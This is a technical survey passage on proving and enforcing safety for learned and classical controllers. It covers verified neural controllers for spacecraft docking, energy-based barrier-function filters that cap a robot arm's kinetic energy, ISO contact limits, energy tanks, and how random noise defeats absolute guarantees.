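The verifier, Marabou, works on piecewise linear functions. The docking problem suits it because the networks use ReLU, thrust is cut off at a limit, and the exact solution of the equations over a fixed time step is linear in the state and the thrust. Only the speed limit is not piecewise linear, because it involves the lengths of two vectors. The researchers approximated each length by the largest of the vector's projections onto many directions, which is like replacing a circle with a polygon. With 400 directions, the number used in their companion paper, the error is at most 0.003 percent, and they set up the approximation so that this error can only make a safe state count as unsafe.

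Mandal and colleagues trained the controller and the certificate together by counterexample-guided synthesis, using Marabou to search for violations. For each violation, they added several nearby states to the training data so that the networks would correct more than a single point. They required $V$ to fall by $10^{-4}$ per step during training, a thousand times the decrease the verifier checks for, which left some room for error between samples.

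They ran this loop five times for each starting square, with a limit of 12 hours per run. Without the fixed values, one run succeeded for $[-1, 1]$ and none for any larger square. With them, all five runs succeeded for $[-1, 1]$ and $[-2, 2]$, two succeeded for $[-3, 3]$, and none succeeded for $[-4, 4]$ or $[-5, 5]$.

### A chain of certificates

To cover a larger area, the researchers split the approach into stages. The first controller and certificate cover a small square around the chief. The second pair starts from a larger square but only has to bring the deputy to a state where the first certificate is at most 1, since the first proof covers the rest of the approach. Each further stage has the previous stage's safe region as its goal.

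The handover works because a certificate covers moving states as well as the resting states from which the first stage starts. A deputy arriving from further out is moving, so the second stage has to deliver it at a speed and in a direction that the first certificate covers. A simple program switches between the controllers. Every stage ends after finitely many steps, so the whole approach does too.

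A chain of five stages, for $[-3, 3]$, $[-5, 5]$, $[-7, 7]$, $[-9, 9]$ and $[-11, 11]$, took about 5.7 hours to train and verify. This is the sum of the fastest of five runs at each stage, so achieving it would require enough computers to do all five runs at once. Using the average time for the last stage instead brings the total to 7.7 hours. Only two of the five runs succeeded at the first stage, but every run succeeded at the later stages.

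### What the proof assumes

The chain covers a square 22 m wide, whereas the original benchmark starts the deputy up to 150 m away. Across this square the speed limit varies only from 0.20 to 0.23 m/s, so the proof barely tests the part of the limit that depends on distance.

The verified controllers were also designed to make a proof possible, not trained for performance alone. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, describes how the team changed the original network. It reduced the layers from 256 neurons to 20, replaced a smooth activation function with ReLU, started training from 5 m away, removed the current speed and the speed limit from the network's inputs, and changed the reward to favour a direct approach. The team's attempts to verify the original network had failed because it sometimes steered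 the deputy away from the chief for many steps before turning round.

The same paper reports a partial result for a larger area. For positions within 25 m of the chief along each axis, Marabou proved that within 12 steps the deputy either gets closer or slows down, with distance and speed each measured as a sum of absolute values. This rules out the deputy moving away forever without slowing down, but it does not prove docking or address the speed limit.

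The 2024 proof also assumes that the controller knows the exact state and that the thrusters deliver exactly the commanded force. Because $V$ may fall by as little as $10^{-7}$ in a step, the proof allows for almost no disturbance. A real controller might tolerate much larger disturbances, but proving that would require a larger margin.

The proof also covers only the states at the time steps, so the speed could exceed the limit between them. If thrust is constant during a step and the orbital terms are ignored, the velocity changes along a straight line, so the speed never exceeds the higher of its values at the start and end of the step. The limit can still dip slightly during the step if the deputy passes close to the chief. For this spacecraft, with one-second steps, the resulting excess is below one millimetre per second.

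### An energy function from orbital mechanics

Orbital mechanics supplies a function that could do part of the same work without training. Consider

$$E = \tfrac12(\dot x^2 + \dot y^2) - \tfrac32n^2x^2.$$

Differentiating it and putting in the equations of motion gives

$$\dot E = \frac{F_x\dot x + F_y\dot y}{m}.$$

The Coriolis terms cancel because they act at right angles to the motion, and the term $3n^2x$ cancels with the derivative of the second part of $E$. $E$ therefore changes only when the deputy fires its thrusters. This is the pendulum's power balance per unit mass, without friction.

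The critical level is 0.02 (m/s)². At or below it, the speed $v$ satisfies $v^2 \le 0.04 + 3n^2x^2$, and so

$$v \le 0.2 + \sqrt3\,n|x| \le 0.2 + 2nr.$$

The last step holds because $\sqrt3 < 2$ and $|x| \le r$. No higher level works, because a deputy at the chief's position moving just above 0.2 m/s has an energy only slightly above 0.02.

To stay in the set, the deputy must not thrust in its direction of motion when it is on the boundary:

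$$F_x\dot x + F_y\dot y \le 0 \quad\text{wherever } E = 0.02.$$

Switching the thrusters off satisfies this condition everywhere. The speed on this boundary is never below 0.2 m/s, so a controller can always meet it by a clear margin by braking, and the pendulum's problem at its turning points does not arise. But there is no friction to offset even a small push in the wrong direction.

A controller that holds its thrust for a time $T$ has to brake slightly harder. Suppose the deputy moves at 0.2 m/s and fires 1 N at right angles to its motion. The condition holds at that instant, but after one second the speed is 0.217 m/s. If the orbital terms are ignored, it is enough that on the boundary

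$$F_x\dot x + F_y\dot y \le -\frac{T}{2m}\,(F_x^2+F_y^2).$$

A deputy just inside the boundary must likewise not gain enough energy in one step to cross it.

These results do not prove that the deputy will dock. With its thrusters off, a deputy at rest 100 m behind the chief in the same orbit has $E = 0$ and stays there. One that starts at rest 10 m above the chief has slightly negative $E$ and drifts away by about 377 m per orbit without exceeding the speed limit. Since $E$ is lower at that starting point than at the chief, a controller that only reduces $E$ may steer the deputy away from the chief.

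Docking requires a function whose lowest value is at the chief. A designer can create one by making the thrust act like a damped spring, with $F_x = -m(kx + d\dot x)$ and $F_y = -m(ky + d\dot y)$. The function

$$W = E + \tfrac12k(x^2+y^2)$$

then changes at the rate $-d(\dot x^2+\dot y^2)$, and for $k > 3n^2$ it is positive everywhere except at rest at the chief, where it is zero. The only place where the deputy can remain at rest is the chief, so it ends up there. The set $W \le 0.02$ also lies within the speed limit.

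With $k = 0.00016$ and $d = 0.025$ in SI units, this set contains every resting start in $[-11, 11]$, the same square as the five-stage chain, and the thrust stays below 0.1 N. The controller is slow, taking seven or eight minutes from a corner of the square. The argument also assumes that thrust can be adjusted continuously. Because the set extends to about 16 m from the chief, the argument does not show that the deputy stays within the benchmark's outer square. Still, the argument shows that the docking task is easy for classical control. The learned certificate matters mainly as a test of a method that can also handle controllers without such a convenient formula.

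### Work since 2024

The original, larger kind of network remains hard to verify at longer range. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for tools that verify closed loops with neural networks. Its docking problem has the same speed limit and uses a controller with two layers of 256 neurons. The deputy starts between 70 and 106 m from the chief along each axis, moving at up to 0.28 m/s in each direction, and must obey the limit for 40 seconds.

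At each step, the tools enclose all the states the deputy could reach and check that none is unsafe. Two of them, CORA and JuliaReach, returned "unknown", although simulations suggested that the controller was safe. CORA's enclosure grew far too large as its errors accumulated. JuliaReach succeeded when the researchers halved the range of starting velocities.

Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved speed limit, but the choice of starting states probably matters too. At the nearest corner, a deputy with the highest starting velocity moves at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a small error in the enclosure prevents a proof. At half that velocity, the margin is about 0.2 m/s.

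The energy function reaches 0.071 (m/s)² on the full set of starting states, well above the critical level. It reaches only 0.012 (m/s)² on the reduced set, so any controller that meets the thrust condition would keep trajectories from those states within the velocity limit indefinitely, not just for 40 seconds.

Enclosures grow partly because many tools analyse the network and the equations of motion separately, without tracking how their errors are related. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) puts both into a single computation graph that spans all the time steps, and splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose.

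*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair a controller that fails verification instead of retraining it. The controller divides the state space into cells and gives one command in each. When the verifier finds that a cell can lead to an unsafe state, the program looks for a safer command there, and if none exists, it goes back to earlier steps. It changes the command only in the cells that need it. The verifier also checks the motion between steps. The researchers report successful repairs on three tasks, including two-dimensional docking.

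*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) returns to a quadratic energy function for docking under the same type of dynamics. It generates proofs for the proof checker Lean that the deputy obeys its speed limit at every future step and docks within a stated number of steps. The energy shrinks by a fixed factor in each step rather than by a tiny fixed amount, so the proof can give a useful bound on the docking time. However, the speed limit rises by 0.5 m/s for every metre of distance and allows 5.2 m/s at 10 m, compared with 0.22 m/s in the 2024 study.

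## Enforcing an energy limit on any controller at run time

A verifier's proof applies to one trained network and no longer applies once that network is retrained. A seven-joint robot arm also has more state variables than any control problem in the 2026 verification competition. An engineer can instead leave the arm's controller unanalysed and put a *safety filter* between it and the motors. At every control step, the filter receives the controller's command and the arm's measured state. If the command would let the energy rise too fast, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that would not.

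### The condition on motor power

In *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, Califano, Logmans and Roozing build a filter of this kind for the kinetic energy of a robot arm, $K = \tfrac12\dot q^\top M(q)\,\dot q$. They choose a limit $K_{\max}$ and define

$$h = K_{\max} - K.$$

The safe set, where $h \ge 0$, is the sublevel set $K \le K_{\max}$. As shown earlier, $K_{\max}$ and the arm's smallest inertia together give a limit on joint speed.

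The function $h$ is a *control barrier function* if, at every state, the motors can supply some command for which

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. This is the inequality $\dot E \le \alpha(c-E)$ from the earlier proofs, with the sign reversed. There, the engineer had to show that a given controller satisfies it everywhere. Here, it is enough that some command satisfies it, because the filter can then pick that command.

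If the inequality holds at every moment, the arm stays in the safe set. Multiplying $h$ by $e^{\gamma t}$ and differentiating gives $e^{\gamma t}(\dot h + \gamma h)$, which is never negative. Therefore

$$h(t) \ge e^{-\gamma t}\,h(0),$$

and an $h$ that starts non-negative stays non-negative. If the arm starts above the limit, the same calculation shows that the excess energy shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\gamma t}$.

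To turn the inequality into a rule for the motors, let $u$ be the vector of motor torques and $u_g(q)$ the torques that would hold the arm still against gravity. The kinetic energy then changes at the rate $\dot q^\top(u - u_g)$, and the condition becomes

$$\dot q^\top(u - u_g) \le \gamma\,(K_{\max} - K).$$

The left side is the motors' power minus the power that goes into lifting the arm. The right side is an allowance that shrinks to zero as the energy approaches the limit. Neither side includes friction, which only lowers the energy further.

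### The smallest correction

Many commands satisfy this inequality, including ones that simply stop the arm. To interfere as little as possible, the filter solves

$$\min_u\; |u - u_{\text{nom}}|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot q^\top(u - u_g) \le \gamma\,(K_{\max} - K),$$

where $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the *nominal* command, the one that the controller issued. This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve in well under a millisecond at this size.

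With a motor at every joint and no torque limits, the solution has a formula. Let

$$\Delta = \dot q^\top(u_{\text{nom}} - u_g) - \gamma\,(K_{\max} - K)$$

be the power by which the nominal command exceeds the allowance. If $\Delta \le 0$, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends

$$u = u_{\text{nom}} - \frac{\Delta}{|\dot q|^2}\,\dot q.$$

The correction has power $-\Delta$, so this command's power exactly equals the allowance. A smaller correction would not be enough, because a change of size $s$ in the torques can lower the power by at most $s\,|\dot q|$. Removing $\Delta$ therefore takes a change of at least $\Delta/|\dot q|$, which is the size of this correction. For example, if two joints turn at 1 and 2 rad/s and the command is 1 W over the allowance, the filter subtracts 0.2 N m from the first torque and 0.4 N m from the second, removing 0.2 W and 0.8 W.

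The correction always removes energy, so the filter works like extra friction that appears only when needed. Whenever the filter acts, the nominal command's power exceeds the allowance and the corrected command's does not, so the correction itself has negative power. This argument does not use the formula, and it also holds with torque limits, as long as the nominal command respects them and the program has a solution.

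The wheel with the 2 N m motor has a moment of inertia of 1 kg m² and a limit of 4 rad/s, which corresponds to 8 J. If the controller always requests full torque, the filter starts to reduce it at 2.5 rad/s with $\gamma = 1$ per second, at 3.8 rad/s with $\gamma = 10$, and at 3.96 rad/s with $\gamma = 50$. In every case the permitted torque reaches zero at 4 rad/s. A larger $\gamma$ therefore allows full torque closer to the limit, but the filter then has to cut the torque more quickly.

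The filter needs the joint velocities, the inertia matrix, the gravity torques and the controller's current command, but no model of the controller. The command can come from a designer's formula, a network with a billion parameters or a random number generator. The filter handles only the current command at the arm's current state, whereas a verifier has to bound the network's output at every state it might encounter. The formal theorem assumes that the filtered command varies smoothly enough with the state for the equations of motion to have a unique solution. The calculation with $e^{\gamma t}$ requires only that a solution exists and that the inequality holds along it.

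### Tests on a Franka arm

The researchers tested the filter on the seven-joint Franka arm, which cancels gravity itself and accepts torque commands 1,000 times a second. They used a numerical solver instead of the formula so they could include torque limits and add further constraints later. In the first two experiments, the nominal controller was an *impedance controller*, which makes the arm's tip behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a target point. The spring had a stiffness of 200 N/m, and the damping was deliberately weak.

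In the first test, the target jumped 40 cm sideways, adding 16 J of energy to the virtual spring. Without the filter, the arm's kinetic energy reached 2.3 J. With the limit set to 1 J, the filter kept the kinetic energy below the limit for all four tested values of $\gamma$, from 1 to 50, with a larger margin at lower values. The measured power of the correction was never positive, as the proof predicts.

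The second test imitated a robot slipping off a surface it is pressing against. The researchers tied the arm's tip down with a string, raised the target by 25 cm until the string carried 50 N, and released it. The unfiltered arm gained about 1.7 J of kinetic energy. With the filter, the energy stayed well below the limit at the lower values of $\gamma$ but briefly exceeded it at $\gamma = 50$.

They attribute this breach to the motors, which could not follow the commanded torque quickly enough. The allowance shrinks over roughly $1/\gamma$ seconds, so the motors have about one second to respond at $\gamma = 1$ and 20 milliseconds at $\gamma = 50$. The proof does not rule out the breach because it assumes that the motors deliver the commanded torque instantly.

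### When somebody pushes the arm

A person who pushes the arm adds power that the motor condition leaves out. Call this power $P_{\text{ext}}$. While the filter is correcting the command, the motors' net power equals the allowance, so

$$\dot K = \gamma\,(K_{\max} - K) + P_{\text{ext}}.$$

Under a steady push, the energy settles where the two terms cancel:

$$K - K_{\max} = \frac{P_{\text{ext}}}{\gamma}.$$

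A force of 10 N on a tip moving at 0.5 m/s supplies 5 W. This raises the energy 0.1 J above the limit at $\gamma = 50$ and 1 J above it at $\gamma = 5$. If no push supplies more than $P$ watts, the excess never exceeds $P/\gamma$ for an arm that starts below the limit, so an engineer can lower $K_{\max}$ by that amount and keep the original guarantee. This is the same allowance as for bounded disturbances, and it also requires knowing the bound.

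A low $\gamma$ keeps the arm far from the limit in ordinary operation but barely resists a push. Resisting the push requires a high $\gamma$, and therefore faster motors.

To check the formula, the researchers used the motors to supply a push of exactly known power, which the filter did not take into account. They set the limit to zero and measured the energy at which the arm settled, for several levels of power and six values of $\gamma$ between 5 and 50. The energy rose in proportion to the power, with a slope close to $1/\gamma$.

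They also pushed the arm by hand with the nominal controller switched off, using an energy limit of 0.3 J and $\gamma = 50$. The energy exceeded the limit by less with the filter than without it. The excess was smallest when the filter also used an estimate of the external torques, computed from the arm's sensors, to subtract the estimated power of the push from the allowance. The energy still exceeded the limit briefly, which the researchers attributed to the poor quality of the estimate. By the same formula as before, a power estimate that is steadily 2 W too low leaves an excess of $2/\gamma$ joules. The three pushes were similar but not identical, so the test is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

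### From joules to metres per second

The speed that an energy limit allows depends on the arm's *effective mass*, the mass the arm acts as having when it hits something. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 approximates this as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. Using that approximation, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, estimate 5.545 kg for a Franka arm without a tool. With this mass, $K = \tfrac12mv^2$ gives 0.60 m/s at 1 J, 0.91 m/s at the unfiltered 2.3 J, and 0.33 m/s at 0.3 J.

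These speeds are rough estimates, because the actual effective mass changes with the arm's posture and direction of motion and is usually lower than the approximation. In a posture where the effective mass is 2.5 kg, a limit of 1 J allows 0.89 m/s. A guaranteed speed limit therefore has to use the smallest effective mass that can occur.

ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2016, instead derives limits on the robot from what a person can tolerate. It lists a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. These limits draw on a University of Mainz study that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain at 29 places on the body. For contacts shorter than half a second, the permitted force is twice as high, except on the skull, forehead and face.

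The specification models the struck body part as a mass $m_H$ behind a spring of stiffness $k$, which represents the soft tissue. A robot of effective mass $m_R$ arrives at speed $v$ and compresses the spring until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that common speed is $m_Rv/(m_R+m_H)$. The kinetic energy lost by then is

$$\tfrac12\,\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_Rm_H}{m_R+m_H},$$

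and the spring has stored all of it. A spring pressed with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal at the maximum force gives

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad K_{\max} = \left(1 + \frac{m_R}{m_H}\right)\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}.$$

A body part clamped against a table or a wall cannot move away. This is equivalent to an infinite $m_H$, and the permitted energy falls to $F_{\max}^2/2k$.

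Zanella and colleagues computed the resulting speeds for the Franka arm. The table gives their limits for an effective mass of 5.545 kg, with the corresponding kinetic energy:

| Body region | Free to move | Clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.15 m/s (0.06 J) | 0.10 m/s (0.03 J) |
| Chest | 0.88 m/s (2.2 J) | 0.42 m/s (0.5 J) |
| Lower arm | 1.3 m/s (4.8 J) | 0.34 m/s (0.3 J) |
| Hand | 2.0 m/s (11 J) | 0.31 m/s (0.3 J) |

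The energy limit for a hand is about 40 times lower when the hand is clamped than when it is free. A free hand is light and moves out of the way, so its tissue absorbs little of the arm's energy. The force limit is also twice as high for short contacts, which quadruples the energy the tissue may absorb. The 1 J limit from the Franka test would be acceptable for a free hand, arm or chest, but it is above every clamped limit in the table and far above both limits for the face.

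Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the formula's speed limit highly conservative, partly because the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part do not rebound. Zanella and colleagues reply in their review that this assumption is unnecessary. The force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, so a later rebound does not affect the peak. The derivation above supports them, since it ends at that moment. They object instead that the specification uses the finite mass $m_H$ even for slow, sustained contacts in which the person may be trapped, and so may underestimate the danger, particularly to the neck, hands and arms.

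ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into a full standard, ISO 10218-2:2025. The contact limits are now in an informative annex, which offers guidance but does not impose requirements, and another annex describes how to validate an application against such limits. According to Zanella and colleagues' review, the limits are unchanged. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be collaborative. A filter that limits the arm's energy is thus one part of a safety case. For example, a gripper with a sharp edge concentrates the same force on a smaller area, so it can exceed the pressure limit at an energy that would be harmless with a rounded edge. The standard covers only workplaces where only working adults are allowed, and excludes consumer products, healthcare and places open to the public.

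### Limits that vary with position

A single energy limit for the whole workspace must be low enough for the most vulnerable body part the arm could reach. If the robot cannot tell what it might hit or whether the person could be trapped, it must keep to the limit for a clamped face, 0.10 m/s. In their review, Zanella and colleagues estimate that a robot with reliable information about both could move more than ten times as fast near less sensitive body parts.

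*Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems* supplies a barrier function for limits that depend on position. It was designed for obstacle avoidance, where the safety requirement is a function $d(q)$ of the joint angles that must stay non-negative, such as the distance to the obstacle minus a margin. A filter cannot act on $d$ directly. Its rate of change depends on the joint velocities, and the torques affect those only over time, so no torque appears in the inequality. Singletary, Kolathaya and Ames therefore subtract the kinetic energy and use

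$$h = \alpha_e\,d(q) - K, \qquad \alpha_e > 0.$$

The torques now appear through the motors' power, and the permitted energy falls to zero at the obstacle. If $d$ is constant, the function reduces to the plain limit on kinetic energy.

In their simulations of a six-joint arm, a filter that acted only on commanded velocities avoided the obstacle at low gains but not at high ones. The energy version avoided it for every $\alpha_e$ they tried, and larger values let the arm move faster and closer to the obstacle. The method also works with a rough model, because the engineer can replace $K$ in the allowance with an upper bound on the energy. The simulation used a bound ten times larger than necessary. The same paper derives a version for machines that accept only velocity commands, which adjusts the desired velocity and can be used if the engineer knows how the built-in controller converts velocity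 errors into torque.

Letti and colleagues extend both kinds of barrier to a rigid body that moves and turns freely, such as a drone with enough rotors to push in every direction. In one simulation, a 3 kg disk has to land on a pad, starting from a tilt of 90 degrees. The filter limits only the kinetic energy from motion perpendicular to the pad, to 1.5 J, which corresponds to 1 m/s. The controller exceeded this limit only when it ran without the filter. The same construction can limit the energy of rotation about an axis fixed in space.

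### Counting only motion toward the person

When an arm reaches for an object next to a person's hand, a limit on total kinetic energy counts the energy in the arm's elbow, its sideways motion and the turning of its wrist. Zanella and colleagues later described a filter that counts only the motion of the arm's tip toward an expected contact.

Let $v_d$ be the tip's speed in the direction of the person, negative when the arm retreats. It depends linearly on the joint velocities, $v_d = J_d\,\dot q$, where the row vector $J_d$ follows from the arm's geometry. The effective mass in that direction is

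$$m_d = \frac{1}{J_dM^{-1}J_d^\top},$$

and the filter limits the *directional* kinetic energy

$$K_d = \tfrac12\,m_d\,\max(v_d, 0)^2.$$

When the arm retreats, this energy is zero and the filter leaves the command alone.

The directional energy is never larger than the total. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$v_d^2 = (J_d\,\dot q)^2 \le \left(J_dM^{-1}J_d^\top\right)\left(\dot q^\top M\dot q\right) = \frac{2K}{m_d},$$

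and multiplying by $\tfrac12m_d$ gives $K_d \le K$. Every state that satisfies the total limit therefore satisfies the directional limit with the same budget, but not the other way round.

If the arm keeps the same posture and the same proportions between its joint velocities while the whole motion speeds up, both energies grow with the square of the speed. The directional limit therefore allows a speed higher by a factor of $\sqrt{K/K_d}$. For a puck that slides at 60 degrees to the direction of a person's hand, only half the speed and a quarter of the energy count toward the limit, so the puck may move twice as fast. The factor is 1 if all the energy goes into motion toward the hand.

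In the reaching test described earlier, with a budget of 0.05 J, the directional limit let the tip move at up to 0.56 m/s, four times as fast as the total limit did and close to its unfiltered speed. The directional limit still slowed the arm's approach to the person. The arm's peak directional energy fell from 0.24 J to 0.05 J, which at the same effective mass means a 54 percent lower speed in the protected direction. The 0.56 m/s includes motion in every direction, so part of it must have been sideways, unless the arm reached that speed in a posture with a much lower effective mass.

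The researchers then repeated the same movement with other protected directions. When they protected a direction at right angles to the motion, the filter hardly intervened and the peak speed was 0.57 m/s. They also had the tip trace a circle of radius 17 cm every two seconds. The filter slowed the tip only where the circle led toward the protected side, although the correction also changed the path slightly in other directions.

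In a final experiment, the arm ran into a soft object once with the filter, set to an energy budget of 0.25 J, and once without it. The contact force, estimated from the arm's joint sensors, peaked at 10.3 N with the filter and 13.4 N without it. After the impact, the arm kept pressing with about 9 N in both trials. An energy limit cannot prevent this, because an arm that pushes without moving has no kinetic energy.

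The directional limit allows higher speed, but it only protects against contact in the expected direction. With this limit in place, the arm's total energy reached 1.56 J, about 31 times the 0.05 J budget. The limit does not protect a person who touches the arm from the side or meets its elbow instead of its tip. Zanella and colleagues still recommend the total limit when the contact direction is unknown.

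The directional filter also needs a more detailed model, because $m_d$ and $J_d$ change as the arm moves and their rates of change enter the condition. The proof that the correction only removes energy no longer applies. The smallest change in torque now points along $-M^{-1}J_d^\top$, and its power, a positive multiple of $-\dot q^\top M^{-1}J_d^\top$, can have either sign, so slowing the tip might add energy elsewhere in the arm. An engineer can restore this property by measuring the size of a correction $\delta$ as $\delta^\top M^{-1}\delta$ instead of $|\delta|^2$. The correction then points along $-J_d^\top$, which is equivalent to a force on the tip directly opposing its approach, and therefore always removes energy while the tip is approaching.

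### When no command is good enough

The filter can only choose among the torques that the motors can deliver. At the limit of total kinetic energy, the motors must be able to remove energy at least as fast as gravity supplies it:

$$\sum_i u_{\max,i}\,|\dot q_i| \ge -\dot q^\top u_g,$$

where $u_{\max,i}$ is the largest torque of motor $i$. The pendulum with a 2 N m motor violates this when it falls through the horizontal at 4 rad/s. The quadratic program then has no solution, and the best the filter can do is brake as hard as possible while the arm exceeds the limit. The theorem in *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems* avoids the problem by assuming unlimited torque. With real motors, the engineer has to show that the program always has a solution, or use an energy function that also counts potential energy, so that braking starts earlier.

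A sudden drop in the limit can cause the same failure. Suppose the Franka arm is moving at 0.60 m/s with 1 J when a camera detects a face nearby and the limit drops to 0.03 J. At $\gamma = 50$, the condition immediately requires almost 49 W of braking power, which at this speed means a force of about 80 N on the tip. If the motors can deliver it, the excess falls below 0.03 J in about 70 milliseconds. If they cannot, or if the person is closer than the distance the arm covers in that time, the arm can hit the person with more energy than the new limit allows.

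Shaw Cortez and colleagues found another problem with barriers that depend on position. When a person pushes the arm out of its permitted workspace and it comes to rest there, $h$ is negative and the condition requires the motors to remove kinetic energy that the arm no longer has. The formula divides by $|\dot q|$, so the commanded torque grows without bound as the speed approaches zero, while a person is touching the arm. The plain limit on kinetic energy does not have this problem for a positive $K_{\max}$, because an arm above the limit is always moving.

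Their alternative filters the nominal command without solving an optimization problem. Well inside the safe set, the command passes unchanged. Closer to the boundary, the filter gradually blends it into a fixed safe command, which cancels gravity and pulls the arm back like a spring. At the boundary and beyond, only the safe command remains. In a test, a person pushed a six-joint arm out of its workspace, and the arm returned each time. At one point it passed through a posture where the arm loses a direction of motion, which causes many controllers to fail. The command stays finite everywhere, but the filter may override a nominal controller that was already braking.

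Both Franka studies tested the filter with an impedance controller or with no controller. Zanella and colleagues chose the impedance controller for the directional study because its behaviour is known, which makes comparisons easier. For learned controllers, the evidence is the theorem and the fact that the filter receives a list of torques in either case. The energy limit should carry over, but the experiments do not show how well a trained network performs its task when the arm no longer moves as it did in training. Motor lag could also matter more with a network whose commands jump from one step to the next than it did with the impedance controller, which pulls smoothly like a spring.

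### Passivity and energy tanks

Many robots that work near people have controllers designed to be *passive*. A passive system never gives out more energy than it started with plus what it has received. A passive robot remains stable in contact with any passive object, even if the engineer knows little about that object. The filter on total kinetic energy preserves a controller's passivity because it only removes energy.

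Passivity alone does not limit speed. A compressed spring is passive, but one that holds 100 J can accelerate a 5.545 kg mass to 6 m/s. Zanella and colleagues' review calls the belief that passivity equals safety a common misconception, and Shaw Cortez and colleagues likewise note that passivity does not guarantee compliance with industrial limits on speed and force.

An *energy tank* is a bookkeeping method that makes any controller passive. The software tracks the energy left in the tank, $T$, subtracting the energy the controller puts into the robot and adding the energy it takes out. When $T$ falls to a small reserve $\varepsilon$, the software blocks any command that would put more energy into the robot.

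Benzi and colleagues show how to get an energy limit from such a tank. With gravity cancelled and nobody touching the robot, every joule that leaves the tank becomes kinetic energy, so $K + T$ stays constant and

$$K \le K(0) + T(0) - \varepsilon.$$

Starting the tank at $T(0) = K_{\max} - K(0) + \varepsilon$ keeps the kinetic energy at or below $K_{\max}$. Unlike the barrier filter, the tank does not need the robot's inertia matrix, because the energy delivered is force times velocity, integrated over time.

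The guarantee comes from the tank's initial energy. A tank with 100 J also makes the controller passive, but it allows the same 6 m/s as the spring. An outside push also breaks the equation, because it adds kinetic energy that did not come from the tank. A collision takes energy out of the robot without refilling the tank, which leaves the robot slower than the limit requires. Benzi and colleagues add terms that raise or lower the tank's energy to account for external energy, and they switch on a damper when a push would break the limit. They tested their method only in simulation. Like the interaction-aware version of the Franka filter, it requires a measurement or estimate of the external force.

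## Why random disturbances break the absolute guarantee

The earlier margins for gusts and human pushes do not cover unbounded noise, which many standard models assume. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that most work on safe control still assumes disturbances with known bounds, although common estimation methods such as Kalman filtering can produce unbounded errors. If the noise is Gaussian, a real motor cannot keep a machine below any energy level with certainty. An engineer can still prove that the machine is unlikely to cross the level, but a proof based on physical energy is often weak.

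### Noise adds energy

Take the balanced wheel and add a random torque:

$$J\,d\omega = (u - b\omega)\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

$W$ is *Brownian motion*, the standard model of accumulated noise. Over a time $t$ it changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt t$, independent of its earlier changes. The constant $\sigma$ sets the noise strength. In the examples below, $J = 1$ kg m², $b = 1$ N m s and $\sigma = 0.5$ in matching units. The noise alone changes the speed by about 0.5 rad/s in one second and by about 0.05 rad/s in a hundredth of a second. The speed limit is 4 rad/s unless stated otherwise, so the critical level is 8 J.

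Suppose the noise changes the speed by a small amount $\delta = (\sigma/J)\,dW$. The energy becomes

$$\tfrac12J(\omega+\delta)^2 = \tfrac12J\omega^2 + J\omega\delta + \tfrac12J\delta^2.$$

For a smooth disturbance, $\delta^2$ would be negligible over a short time. For Brownian motion it is not, because $(dW)^2$ averages $dt$. The last term therefore adds energy at the average rate $\sigma^2/(2J)$, and the full power balance is

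$$dE = \left(u\omega - b\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2J}\right)dt + \sigma\omega\,dW.$$

This follows from *Itô's lemma*, the chain rule for random motion. Without noise, it reduces to the earlier balance of motor power and friction.

The term $\sigma^2/(2J)$ arises because energy grows with the square of the speed. At 1 rad/s, a random kick that raises the speed by 0.1 rad/s adds 0.105 J, while one that lowers it by the same amount removes only 0.095 J. Both kicks are equally likely, so the noise adds energy on average, at a rate of 0.125 W in this example. For a machine with many joints, *Stochastic Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2026) gives the corresponding term as $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\sigma\sigma^\top\nabla^2H)$, where $H$ is the stored energy and $\nabla^2H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives.

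The random term $\sigma\omega\,dW$ averages zero, but it carries the wheel over the limit. At exactly 4 rad/s with the motor off, friction removes 16 W, so the energy falls by about 0.016 J on average over the next millisecond. The random term has a standard deviation of 0.063 J over the same millisecond, so the energy has a 40 percent chance of rising. Over shorter times this chance approaches one half, because the effect of friction shrinks in proportion to the time, while the effect of the noise shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the time. The wheel therefore crosses the boundary even though Nagumo's condition holds there by a wide margin.

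Noise also weakens passivity, the property that limits how much energy a system can give out. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes strong passivity, where the energy bound holds with probability one, from weak passivity, where it holds only on average. Friction on every moving part is not enough to guarantee strong passivity.

### The wheel eventually exceeds every speed limit

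With the motor off, the noise keeps adding energy and friction removes more of it the faster the wheel turns. The two balance on average when $b\omega^2$ averages $\sigma^2/(2J)$. The speed settles into a bell curve around zero with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2bJ}.$$

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.35 rad/s, so the limit of 4 rad/s is more than 11 standard deviations away. But a bell curve never reaches zero, so over any one-second period the wheel has some chance $p > 0$ of exceeding the limit, even if it starts that second at rest. Its chance of staying within the limit for $n$ seconds is therefore at most $(1-p)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

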